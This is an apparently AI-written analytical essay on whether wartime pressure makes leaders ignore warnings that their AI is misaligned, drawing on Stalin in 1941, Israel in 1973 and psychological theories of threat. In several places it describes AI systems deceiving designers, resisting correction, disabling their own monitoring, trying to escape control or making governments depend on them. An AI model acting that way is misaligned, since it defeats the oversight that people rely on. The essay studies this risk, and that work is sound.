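# Does facing an enemy sharpen or dull leaders' attention to warnings about their own AI?

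## The claim that leaders facing an enemy discount warnings

The discounting thesis is the claim that leaders who face an enemy give too little weight to warnings about a system they rely on. Debates about artificial intelligence usually concern a narrower version, which holds that because a government at war or in an arms race needs its AI to win, it will play down signs that the AI has turned against it. If the thesis is right, good evidence of danger will not be enough to make such a government stop. Otherwise, leaders at war might examine their AI systems more closely than leaders at peace do, or might distrust sound systems and abandon them.

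### What a warning about an AI would look like

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, possibly while hiding this. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a similar definition from the International AI Safety Report 2026: having goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. An ordinary malfunction, such as a targeting program mistaking a school for a barracks, shows up in the program's results, but a misaligned program might choose targets correctly for months. A good record in the field is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave later.

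According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an AI far more capable than humans and pursuing different goals would have reasons to deceive its designers and resist correction, and experts disagree on whether people would detect it in time. Experts also disagree about the danger itself, and some whose views appear in the International AI Safety Report think it implausible that humans would lose control of an AI system.

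So a warning is unlikely to arrive as proof. It might be a failed test, in which evaluators leave a model an apparent chance to disable its own monitoring and the model takes it. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* summarises the report's acknowledgement that tests before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world. A sceptical general could use that to dismiss a failure, though it ought to make him equally wary of a pass. A warning might also be an incident, such as the multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated in August 2026 with the evaluation organisation METR. Or it might come from an engineer who has worked with the system and thinks its logs look wrong but cannot yet say why. Each of these could have an innocent explanation: the test was unrealistic,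 somebody misconfigured the software, or the engineer never liked the project.

### Why leaders might look away

Leaders facing an enemy may discount warnings about their AI first because they need it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe how US Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Working through Palantir's Maven Smart System, Claude produced about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A commander who withdraws such a system mid-campaign must find people to do its work that same day. Sometimes there is no substitute. According to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*, Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems when a senior official reviewed the Pentagon's AI contracts. A misaligned AI might even try to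 make leaders need it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that such a system could offer engineering instructions to governments with little to lose and much to gain, and promise them world domination in return.

Fear of falling behind works differently, since a leader can accept a warning in full and still press on. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, came close to stating this as policy when he wrote, in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and set up a board with power to waive any requirement not in statute. He did not define "alignment", which could cover anything from hidden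 aims to a chatbot that follows instructions badly, so the sentence is weaker evidence for the thesis than it looks. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's own guidelines, but that finding alone does not show that facing an enemy is the reason.

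Leaders may also doubt a warning because the people who raise it have interests of their own. An engineer may have opposed the programme from the start, a rival agency may want the programme's budget, and an ally may want help with its own war. An enemy also has reason to plant an alarm, because he gains if his opponent switches off its best weapon. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth promising "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", under which testers are seen as obstacles even before they find a problem.

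This last reason changes what the thesis claims. A leader who doubts the person giving the warning is suspicious, but of that person rather than of the system. In its strongest form, then, the discounting thesis requires only that need, fear of a rival and distrust of critics all push leaders towards keeping the system running. It does not require that threat makes them relaxed or careless.

### Stalin in 1941

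On 22 June 1941 Germany launched a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, despite their non-aggression pact. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of David Murphy's book of the same name, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that reached Stalin in 1940 and 1941. German reconnaissance aircraft flew deep over Soviet territory more than 200 times, according to an editors' note on *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear* (TASS, 1941), a disclaimer the Soviet news agency issued eight days before the invasion.

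Stalin had reasons to discount warnings of a German invasion. He had purged the leadership of his own army and needed time to rebuild it, which the pact gave him, on one reading that Steury describes. The historian Kirill Anderson, in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, says that Stalin hoped for a later war and preferred the reports that predicted one. Stalin also distrusted the people who warned him. Six days before the invasion, an informant in the German air ministry, codenamed Starshina, reported that an attack was imminent. *Why did Hitler's imperial dreams take Stalin by surprise?* (Mallinson, 2021) recounts that Stalin wrote on the report that this was "no source but a disinformer". Steury points out that he had no particular reason to trust Churchill or Roosevelt either, and once he believed in a conspiracy to deceive him, any sign of an ulterior motive confirmed his belief. His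 officers could see which reports he wanted. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence and insisted on telling Stalin the truth, was shot in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, prospered after suppressing or altering reports that Stalin would not have liked.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Anderson stresses that the reports contradicted one another, and Steury faults Murphy for treating some German troop movements as signs of invasion when they had other explanations. The Russian historian Arsen Martirosyan, who is known for defending Stalin's war record, blames a lack of reliable evidence. Yet by his own count, in BBC News' *Barbarossa Hitler Stalin* (2011), Soviet intelligence named the exact or nearly exact date of the invasion 47 times in the ten days before it. Despite his caveats, Steury holds Stalin alone responsible.

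The parallel with AI is loose in one respect, because these warnings were about what another state would do. Stalin was relying on the pact to give him time, not on a machine of his own that was under suspicion.

### Israel in 1973

The Israeli case is closer to reliance on a machine. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, and the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, blamed the surprise above all on military intelligence, whose analysts held to what Israelis called "the conception". This was the belief that Egypt would not go to war before it had the air power to strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. When troops massed on both fronts in unprecedented numbers, the analysts read the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise. The director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had also assured the army that he could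 always give enough notice for an orderly call-up of the reserves. The army based its defence on that promise and prepared no detailed plan in case he could not keep it.

The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) summarises an explanation by Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of international relations, for why the promise seemed so safe. Israel had secret listening devices on telephone and cable lines outside Cairo, and Prime Minister Golda Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, were certain that these would reveal any Arab move. After one fell into Egyptian hands, officials restricted the devices' use and gave Zeira sole authority to activate them. Officers begged him to do so in the first days of October, but he refused until the morning of the war. Dayan and the chief of staff were reassured because they believed that the devices were running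 and had picked up nothing.

Zeira's share of the blame is still disputed, and Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, notes that Israelis continue to argue over whether the intelligence officers or the politicians failed. Two other facts matter more to the claim that leaders facing an enemy discount warnings. On Bar-Joseph's account, nobody warned Dayan that the devices were off, so he had no such warning to discount. Israel's leaders were also not especially afraid. *The fog of certainty* (Brookings, 2017) traces the error partly to overconfidence after the victory of 1967. The 1973 case is therefore good evidence that relying on a trusted source can lead people to neglect other evidence, but it does little to show that fear of an enemy causes this.

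### The AI version

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made the AI version of this argument in 2024. He argued that a developer that caught its model trying to escape its control might not be persuaded to stop using it. He deliberately chose a hard case, since evidence of misalignment could hardly be clearer. His example concerns a company, whose rivals can take its customers. A government whose rival can bomb its cities has a stronger motive to carry on. But the argument is a prediction about human behavior, and it needs checking against what people have done.

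*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model of an AI race. In the model, a "warning shot", meaning a disaster short of human extinction, changes little because the winner still takes nearly everything, although many expect such a disaster to bring the competitors to their senses as a kind of Chernobyl. It can even speed up the race when each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's.

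To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if it launches first and 30 per cent if its rival does, and puts the harm of a catastrophe at 100 units, whoever causes it. Launching first then cuts its expected harm from 30 units to 10, a reduction of 20. If a warning shot convinces the state that a catastrophe would do twice the harm, the expected harms become 60 and 20, and the reduction from launching first doubles to 40. The worse the danger looks, the more urgent it seems to keep the technology out of the rival's hands. This result depends on the assumption that somebody will launch regardless, and the model has an exception for a disaster severe enough to bring in liability rules or an agreement to share the winnings.

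Both sides in this model believe the warning without discounting it, raise their estimate of the danger and keep racing. From outside, they look the same as leaders who never took in the warning, because the system stays in use either way. Continued use therefore does not by itself show that leaders were inattentive. Neither does Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment, in which he acknowledges the risk but puts other concerns above it.

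### Two errors, and four kinds of sharper attention

Leaders can make two kinds of mistake about a system or a source. Wrongful trust means continuing to use one that is treacherous or faulty, and wrongful suspicion means withdrawing or ignoring one that is sound. Kane and Chaudhry call these over-trusting and under-trusting in military AI. Stalin made both mistakes at once when he wrongly suspected his source Starshina and so went on trusting Hitler.

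The discounting thesis predicts that leaders will trust AI systems they should not. But an enemy makes both possible errors more harmful. Giving up a sound system could mean losing a war, and keeping a treacherous one risks having it fail or turn on its users at the worst moment. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off mathematically, but the presence of an enemy does not by itself determine whether a sensible leader should be more or less willing to trust the system.

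The opposing claim, that an enemy sharpens attention, is also ambiguous, because "sharper" can mean four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A leader who feels threatened may search more, asking for more reports, more tests and a second opinion. Stalin and Zeira searched too little or too late. Stalin ordered air reconnaissance along the border only on 18 June, four days before the invasion, and Zeira left his devices off. Even when leaders do search, they may still be surprised. The pilot sent up on Stalin's order saw frontier regions packed with troops and tanks, but the invasion still came as a complete surprise.

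Sharper attention can mean a lower alarm threshold, so that a leader acts on weaker evidence. The Agranat Commission thought the Israeli chief of staff should have done this by recommending a large call-up on 5 October, even though the enemy's intentions were still unclear. With a lower threshold, leaders act on more true warnings but also on more false ones. A leader who shuts down every AI system at its first odd reading will soon remove any treacherous ones, but will eventually lose all the sound ones too.

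Better sensitivity means telling true warnings from false ones more accurately, and it is much harder to demonstrate. Brookings offers Aharon Yariv, Israel's intelligence chief in 1967, as a model. He had assumed that Egypt would not attack while it was busy with a war in Yemen, but he changed his assessment days before the Six-Day War. Israel struck first in that war, so nobody can be sure whether his alarm was true. Even if it had been confirmed, we would not know whether he was discerning or merely quick to worry. Telling the two apart also requires knowing how a person treats false warnings, which histories of famous surprises seldom record.

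Finally, leaders can be alert to the wrong threat. Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, reviews the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky's finding that Stalin, while Germany was preparing to invade, was "ultimately fatally distracted" by an obsession with the supposed danger from Britain. Haslam goes further and describes a Kremlin that deeply distrusted every capitalist state. A wartime government could similarly search for spies in its ministries and hidden flaws in foreign equipment while still relying on its own misaligned AI to draw up target lists.

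## Theories of how threat changes the handling of warnings

Stalin and Zeira both failed to use evidence, but two famous failures cannot establish how people under threat usually treat warnings. Psychologists have studied that question for half a century, and their theories predict different effects.

### Conflict theory

Janis and Mann (1977), in *Emergency Decision Making*, analysed how people respond to disaster warnings. When officials warn that a river may flood, some residents stay put, some flee in a panic, and others check the roads, pack and leave in good time. Janis and Mann proposed that people who hear a warning ask themselves a few basic questions, and that their answers determine which of five patterns their behaviour follows. Conflict theory is named after the conflict people feel when every option seems to carry a serious risk.

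The householder first asks whether he is in danger if he stays. If he thinks not, he carries on as before, which the theory calls unconflicted adherence. If he thinks he is, he asks whether leaving is dangerous too. If leaving seems safe, he goes without much thought and may drive into the flood. The theory calls this unconflicted change. People in both patterns handle warnings badly because they are too calm. A careers handout from the University of Calgary, which applies the same patterns to choosing an occupation, describes such people as indifferent and under little stress.

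When staying and leaving both look dangerous, the householder asks whether he can realistically hope to find a better option. If he can't, he is likely to fall into defensive avoidance: he puts off the decision, leaves it to his wife, or persuades himself that the river never rises that far. *Coping with serious threat*, which applied the theory to the nuclear arms race, explains that people must keep some hope of a good decision before they will face the problem. If the householder does have hope, he asks whether he has time to look for the better option. If he thinks time is too short, he becomes hypervigilant, chasing every rumour and seizing the first escape he sees. He is likely to be vigilant, searching for information and weighing it before he decides, only if he thinks he has enough time.

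In conflict theory, vigilance requires awareness of a serious risk, hope of a better option and enough time. An enemy can make leaders more aware of a risk and still ruin their decision by leaving no time for it. Leaders can be vigilant even in the gravest danger, and Janis himself thought that ExComm, President Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis, had been. Fear has a simpler role in affective intelligence theory, which holds that anxiety interrupts habit and makes people look for new information.

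Not all tests have supported the theory. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, tested its prediction that people are more vigilant under moderate stress than under low or high stress. She analyzed questionnaires from executives at 263 medium-sized manufacturers that had opened or expanded plants or were planning to. Of her four measures of vigilance, only the number of alternatives considered followed the predicted curve, and only weakly. Opening a factory is usually less stressful than fighting a war, so the study may have included few people under extreme stress. Still, it is a reason not to treat the five patterns as established fact.

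### Threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed a gloomier theory, in which hope and time have no special role. They argued that when a person, group or organisation is threatened, people attend to fewer sources of information and decisions move up the hierarchy into fewer hands. Both effects push people towards whatever response they have practised most. An enemy army clearly fits the theory's definition of a threat, which Amabile and Conti (1999), who used the theory to study a company that was cutting its workforce, describe as an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests.

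Concentrated control can cause warnings to be missed because one person's mistake can shut out everyone else's knowledge, as happened when Zeira alone controlled Israel's listening devices. That case fits the theory imperfectly because Israel's leaders felt little threat at the time. Concentrated control could also help, because a leader who makes every decision himself can shut a system down quickly if he becomes convinced that it is dangerous.

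Falling back on habit is often sensible. A fire crew facing a familiar kind of fire does well to follow its drills, and Staw and colleagues discussed both useful and harmful consequences of rigidity. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) places the harm mainly in crises that are new or unusually large. An AI that hides its aims would be new to almost any army. The paper also argues that organisations can reduce rigidity by borrowing from those that run dangerous operations with few accidents, and from crew resource management, which teaches airline crews to share information and junior members to challenge a captain.

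Staw and colleagues based their case on earlier studies, including mid-century laboratory experiments on stress, and collected no new data. More than four decades later, DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the research that followed and still asked scholars to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions. That gap makes the theory hard to apply to a leader who faces threats from both an enemy and a suspect AI. If his attention narrows, the theory does not establish which of the two he will focus on.

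A rival view, prospect theory, holds that people take more risks when they face losses. George and colleagues (2006) combined it with threat rigidity to explain how organisations respond to pressure. Prospect theory suggests that a leader who is losing a war might gamble instead of doing what he always does. But it is hard to say which choice is the gamble, since keeping a suspect AI and fighting without it are both risky.

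### The signal-detection rule

Judging whether a leader responded wrongly to a warning requires some idea of how strong a warning should be before the leader acts on it. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals, provides a rule. *Introduction to Detection Theory* (Nowak, 2011) derives the rule by finding the decision with the lowest expected loss, and the same derivation applies to an AI under suspicion.

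Suppose a system fails a safety test. If 30 per cent of misaligned systems fail this test and 10 per cent of sound ones do, a failure is three times as likely to come from a misaligned system. That number, 3, is the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Now let p be the probability, after the failure, that the system is misaligned. Keeping it has an expected cost of p times the cost of wrongful trust. Withdrawing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of wrongful suspicion. The leader should withdraw it when keeping it is the more expensive choice, which happens when:

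p / (1 − p) > cost of wrongful suspicion / cost of wrongful trust

The left side is the odds that the system is misaligned. By Bayes' theorem, these equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Moving the earlier odds to the right side turns them upside down, into the odds that the system is sound, and gives the rule:

**Withdraw if: likelihood ratio > (prior odds that the system is sound) × (cost of wrongful suspicion / cost of wrongful trust)**

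The right side is the alarm threshold. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives a fuller version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. In that version, the more a leader gains by keeping a sound system, the stronger the evidence he should require before giving it up.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its AI is misaligned, so the odds that it is sound are 9 to 1. In peacetime, withdrawing a sound system does 1 unit of harm and keeping a misaligned one does 9. The table shows how war might change the threshold.

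| Situation | Odds that the system is sound | Cost of wrongful suspicion | Cost of wrongful trust | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| War makes wrongful suspicion five times as costly | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| War makes both errors five times as costly | 9 | 5 | 45 | 1 |
| War makes wrongful suspicion five times as costly and raises the chance of misalignment to 25 per cent | 3 | 5 | 9 | About 1.7 |

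In peacetime the threshold is 1, so the failed test, with its ratio of 3, is enough. It raises the chance of misalignment from 10 to 25 per cent, and the government should withdraw the system. If war makes only wrongful suspicion five times as harmful, the threshold rises to 5 and the same failure is no longer enough. The government then keeps an AI that it believes has a one-in-four chance of being misaligned. It understands the warning, but withdrawing the system would cause an expected harm of 3.75 units, against 2.25 for keeping it. If war makes both errors five times as harmful, the threshold returns to 1 and the government should again act on the failed test.

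Pressure alone, then, does not determine whether leaders err toward suspicion or trust. For war to raise the threshold for acting on a warning by changing the harm each error does, it must increase the harm from wrongful suspicion by a larger factor than the harm from wrongful trust. This is plausible for an AI that plans supply convoys, because losing it would slow an army down and a treacherous one could do only limited damage. It is much less plausible for an AI that controls weapons.

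War can also change the other numbers. If an enemy might have tampered with the system, the prior chance that something is wrong goes up and the threshold comes down, as in the table's last row. But an enemy who plants false alarms weakens the evidence. If 20 per cent of sound systems then appear to fail the test instead of 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1.5, and a sensible leader pays less attention to a failure.

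The rule as stated offers only two choices, but Swets and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can set several thresholds for actions of different severity. In wartime, a failed test might be too weak a warning to justify withdrawing an AI but still justify a second test or a human check on each target. It is harder to use the rule to defend a government that does nothing after such a test.

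Real leaders also don't know how likely their AI is to be misaligned or how often warnings about it are wrong. In medicine, surgery or an autopsy usually reveals whether the patient had the disease, so researchers can work out how often a test is wrong. Swets and colleagues contrast this with lie detection, where courts may convict the wrong person and even a confession may be false. Hidden misalignment is closer to lie detection, because a system that passes every inspection could be aligned or just good at passing inspections. Two reasonable leaders could therefore start with very different estimates of the risk and reach opposite decisions after the same warning.

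### Whether threat moves the threshold or improves sensitivity

Lowering the threshold for acting on warnings is not the same as improving judgement. Swets and colleagues give the example of breast cancer screening. If doctors follow up every case where the probability of cancer is at least 5 per cent, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cut-off to 2 per cent might catch 95 of the cancers but alarm 50 of the healthy women. The doctors are no better at telling the two groups apart. To get better at that, they need better evidence or a better way of combining the evidence they have.

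Two experiments gave different answers about which of these changes under threat. Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021), in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, told some participants that they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic in front of judges. All participants then watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and decided whether they were in a factory that made mostly televisions or one that made mostly telephones. Being in one factory earned them points and being in the other lost them points, whatever they answered, and they earned more for answering correctly.

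Calm participants recognised the good factory 80 per cent of the time and the bad one only 72 per cent, while threatened participants recognised them 76 and 77 per cent of the time. Threat removed a bias towards good news but did not make people more accurate overall, and threatened participants did not look at more items before answering. The analysis covered only 83 people, but the result counts against the discounting thesis, since "our AI is misaligned" is the kind of bad news that a calm person might be slow to accept. However, participants did not have to give up anything useful when they admitted they were in the bad factory, as leaders might if they admitted their AI was misaligned.

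In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, participants tried to spot a striped pattern that another image quickly covered, and on half of the trials they risked an electric shock. The threat of shock made them better at telling whether the pattern was there, but no more inclined to say it was. This kind of sharper attention would help a leader most, but seeing a faint pattern is very different from judging whether an engineer's report about software is true.

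### Error management theory

Error management theory is a proposed explanation for why people tend to make one kind of mistake rather than another when they are unsure. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, argued that when one kind of mistake was repeatedly more harmful than its opposite during human evolution, natural selection favoured minds that tend to make the less harmful one. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, illustrate this with snakes: people sometimes mistake a stick for a snake, which does no harm, but rarely mistake a snake for a stick. Engineers build smoke alarms on the same principle, accepting false alarms from burnt toast so that the alarm will go off when the house is on fire.

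Haselton and Buss tested the idea on courtship. They expected women to underestimate men's willingness to commit, because trusting a man who then left would have harmed an ancestral woman more than doubting one who stayed. Among 217 students, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while men rated it at 3.96. That difference fits the theory but doesn't show which sex was right. Their other prediction is more relevant here: a bias should change when the harm from each kind of error changes. They predicted that men, who tend to overestimate women's sexual interest, would not do so with their own sisters, and a second study of 289 people found this pattern.

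McKay and Efferson (2010) stress in *The subtleties of error management* that biased behaviour does not prove biased thinking. A leader can switch off an AI that he considers probably sound, for the same reason that people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. The signal-detection rule already covers this case. Error management theory adds the claim that evolution may have distorted the beliefs themselves, so that people sincerely see more danger than the evidence supports. McKay and Efferson point out that this claim requires a further assumption, that people have a limited ability to form accurate probabilities.

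The theory seems at first to favour suspicion in wartime. Johnson and colleagues include an argument by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that a state does better to overestimate its rivals' aggression than to assume they are harmless and risk an attack. By the same reasoning, a leader might do well to suspect his AI of treachery too readily.

But the reasoning depends on false alarms doing little harm. Suppose that leaving a building when there is no fire does 1 unit of harm and staying in a burning one does 99. It then makes sense to leave whenever the chance of fire is above 1 per cent. If the building is a hospital and moving the patients needlessly does 50 units of harm, the chance must be above about a third. Withdrawing a vital AI in the middle of a campaign is like emptying the hospital. Even Tetlock's argument is weaker than it looks, because a state that arms against a harmless rival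 may frighten that rival into arming too.

The theory predicts overconfidence when the possible gains are large enough. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, used it to explain a wide range of biases. Johnson and colleagues include among these both wariness of dangerous people and overestimating one's own control. They also note that risk-taking increases as time runs out, as when a football team throws a desperate long pass in the last seconds. A leader near defeat might trust a doubtful weapon for the same reason. Because these biases evolved under ancient conditions, they may operate today whether or not they suit the actual stakes.

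### A commander warned about a useful AI

Suppose that ten days into a campaign, an engineer tells a commander that the logs of his targeting AI look wrong. According to conflict theory, his reaction depends heavily on whether he has a replacement. With no other system and no staff to do the work by hand, he is likely to avoid the problem, perhaps by ordering a review for after the war, as the discounting thesis predicts. If he has a tested replacement and a quiet week, he should examine the AI more carefully than a complacent ministry would in peacetime. If he has a replacement but must decide before tonight's raids, he may scrap a sound system over a few odd log entries.

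Threat rigidity predicts that the engineer will struggle to reach the commander and that, if the report does get through, the commander will do whatever his army is most used to doing. An army that has relied on the AI for years would keep it running. One that adopted it last spring, after decades of choosing targets by hand, might go back to the old way at the first sign of trouble. Rigidity can therefore lead a commander to distrust a sound AI as well as to trust a faulty one.

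If the commander weighs the harm from each kind of mistake even roughly as the signal-detection rule recommends, he will demand strong evidence against an AI he cannot do without and accept weak evidence against one that could turn its weapons on his own troops, though the same AI may fit both descriptions.

Error management theory predicts that a commander will be suspicious if he thinks a false alarm would do little harm, but it doesn't predict whom or what he would suspect. Humans evolved under threat from other people, not from software, so he may find it easier to suspect the engineer of disloyalty than to suspect the program. Yet Haselton and Nettle's list of biases also includes the illusion of animacy, the tendency to see inanimate things as alive. An AI that talks like a colleague might therefore provoke the same mistrust as a colleague who seems to be hiding something.

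## Experiments on anxiety, anger and the search for information

A person who faces a danger may be afraid, angry or disgusted, though theories often treat threat as a single condition. Since the 1980s, political psychologists have tested whether these emotions change how people look for information and how firmly they hold their existing beliefs. Most participants were ordinary Americans thinking about elections or terrorism. The experiments still bear on the discounting thesis, because a leader who looks for information is less likely to miss a warning about his AI.

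### Affective intelligence theory

The political scientist George Marcus developed affective intelligence theory with Michael MacKuen and W. Russell Neuman while trying to settle an argument about voters. One school thought that Americans vote out of party loyalty, and another that they compare the candidates and pick whichever serves them best. Marcus (2017) argues in *How Affective Intelligence Theory Can Help Us Understand Politics* that each school had mistaken what voters sometimes do for what they always do. The theory tries to predict when voters will switch between relying on party loyalty and comparing the candidates.

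The theory starts from the idea that people act mostly out of habit. A commuter changes gear without deciding to, and a loyal Republican does not reconsider his party at every election. Two emotions regulate these habits. Enthusiasm rises while a familiar way of getting something good works, and gives way to frustration when it fails. Anger rises when somebody commits a familiar kind of offence, and it triggers a practised response, such as making a scornful remark or closing ranks with allies. The theory's founders called the mechanism that runs learned behaviour the dispositional system.

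Alongside it, a surveillance system scans for anything unexpected. When it detects something, the person becomes anxious, and the anxiety interrupts whatever habit they were following. Novelty and uncertainty trigger this reaction, so a danger that people know well may make them angry without making them anxious. These reactions begin before conscious thought. Marcus cites experiments by Benjamin Libet suggesting that the brain takes about half a second to produce conscious experience, and has already made many quick judgements by then.

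To explain why anxiety should weaken old loyalties, Marcus borrows an idea from the neuroscientist Jeffrey Gray, who thought that consciousness exists to correct errors. Habits work well in familiar situations but are likely to cause mistakes in unfamiliar ones, so an anxious person does better to set them aside and think. The theory predicts that anxious people will rely less on their convictions, feel less solidarity with their own group, pay more attention to new information and become more willing to compromise. Angry people should do the reverse and fall back on what they already believed.

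An army that has used a targeting program for two years trusts it largely out of habit. If the theory is right, an anxious commander should be more willing than usual to question that trust and read an engineer's report about odd entries in the program's logs, while an angry commander should trust the program at least as much as before. The discounting thesis would then hold for angry leaders but not for anxious ones.

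### Whether anxious people search more

Valentino, Hutchings and colleagues (2008), in *Is a Worried Citizen a Good Citizen?*, compared anxiety and anger in two experiments, and both results fit the theory. In the first, they induced anxiety, anger or enthusiasm directly. Any of the three could lead people to say they would pay attention to the election campaign, but anger reduced the total amount of information they sought. In the second, participants encountered realistic political threats that aroused several emotions at once, and only anxiety increased how much people searched and learned.

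But people often report searching more than they do. Funck and Lau (2024), in *A Meta‐Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search*, combined the results of earlier studies. In studies where people described their own searching, Funck and Lau found weak but statistically reliable links between search and anxiety, anger and enthusiasm. In studies that measured searching objectively, they found no link with anxiety or enthusiasm. "Statistically reliable" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and a reliable effect can be tiny. If anxiety and searching had a correlation of 0.1, which social scientists usually call small, anxiety would account for 1 per cent of the variation in how much people search.

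This seriously weakens the case that fear will make leaders vigilant. Anxious people may notice their own worry and infer that they were paying close attention. Funck and Lau also found little reliable evidence that emotions change whether voters use mental shortcuts or weigh evidence, although the theory predicts that anxious people will deliberate more. Effects that appear only in certain conditions can be lost in an average, so the threats that Valentino and colleagues used may have made people search. But the result from Valentino and colleagues is still too fragile to support a general prediction about what frightened people do.

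Anxiety might also weaken people's loyalties without making them look for more information. Schoen (2010), in *Economic crisis, anxiety, and the affective intelligence model*, used a random-sample survey of German voters at the 2009 federal election, held during the financial crisis. Voters who were anxious about the crisis were no more interested in politics or the campaign than others, and anxiety had no sizeable effect on how much they followed the media or talked about politics. It did weaken the influence of party identification on their votes. A leader who reacted like these voters would trust his AI less without learning more about it, and might abandon a sound system as easily as a treacherous one.

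### Whether the emotion comes first

In 2008 Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz objected that affective intelligence theory may have cause and effect the wrong way round. Brader (2011) summarises and replies to their argument in *The Political Relevance of Emotions*. They suggest that emotions may simply rationalise preferences people already hold. A voter who has decided to abandon his party's president may tell a survey that the president makes him anxious. Anxious voters would then be less loyal, as the theory predicts, but the disloyalty would have produced the anxiety. Similarly, a minister who wants to be rid of an AI contractor may come to feel anxious about its product, while a colleague who championed the contract stays calm.

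Brader replied that even if Ladd and Lenz were right about the survey data, numerous experiments contradict their explanation. Experimenters can make randomly chosen people anxious and see what changes. *The anxious and ambivalent partisan* (2016) describes one such experiment on a national sample of American adults in autumn 2013. After inducing an emotion, the experimenter asked participants what they liked and disliked about Barack Obama. Anxious participants recalled more current matters, while enthusiastic ones recalled more long-standing ones. Because Obama's administration was going through a turbulent time, anxious Democrats became more ambivalent about him, especially those most exposed to newspaper coverage.

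That experiment answers the objection well, because the experimenter induced the anxiety. The anxiety was also "incidental", meaning its cause had nothing to do with Obama. Fear of an enemy might therefore make a leader reconsider something other than the enemy, such as his own AI. But the Democrats only recalled what they already knew, and anxiety could not remind a leader of a failed test he had never heard about.

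Another weakness of surveys is that people may misremember their feelings, and most research on emotion in politics relies on such memories. In *A Feeling Person's Game*, Civettini and Redlawsk (2005) tested these memories with a simulated primary election. Information about the candidates appeared and disappeared on a screen, much as it comes and goes in a real campaign. Participants reported their feelings immediately after viewing an item and tried to recall them later. Their memories were roughly accurate but contained many errors, and more anxious participants were more likely to remember feelings they had not reported at the time.

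The same experiment also gave some support to a rival account, motivated reasoning, in which people process new information to protect their existing views. Earlier studies had found that learning something bad about a candidate can make his supporters like him more, and Civettini and Redlawsk found a clear bias against updating rationally. They reasoned that enough bad news must eventually overwhelm a supporter's attachment. A general who has staked his career on an AI system might likewise become more attached to it after its first failed test and waver only after its fifth. He would be discounting warnings, but he might do the same in peacetime, so motivated reasoning gives no reason to think that facing an enemy makes the discounting worse.

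### What anxious people look for

Even if anxiety makes people search for information, it may not help them judge what they find. In *Beyond Surveillance*, Calfano and Kruse (2016) showed 330 non-student adults television advertisements about an impending threat of nuclear terrorism against the United States. The advertisements varied in how vivid they were and in whether they gave a positive or negative picture of the government's ability to respond. Vivid, negative advertisements made people substantially more likely to look through information about the threat, and anxiety helped explain why. Anxiety did not affect whether they checked that the information was reliable.

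The second result matters more for a leader, because collecting more reports does not improve his sensitivity if he doesn't check them. A frightened minister might ask for everything his officials have on an AI system and then believe a forged log planted by the enemy. He might also accept a contractor's reassuring summary without asking who wrote it.

In *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, Albertson and Gadarian (2015) studied anxiety about public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change. They found that anxiety leads people to learn but draws their attention to threatening information in particular. They argue that anxious people want protection and look for information that seems relevant to it. This finding counts against the discounting thesis, since a report that an AI has tried to disable its monitoring is threatening. But a report of enemy submarines is threatening too, and in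 wartime a leader receives many more reports about the enemy than about his software. If he does consider the AI, he may dwell on one failed test and pay little attention to nine passes. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a pass can be weak evidence.

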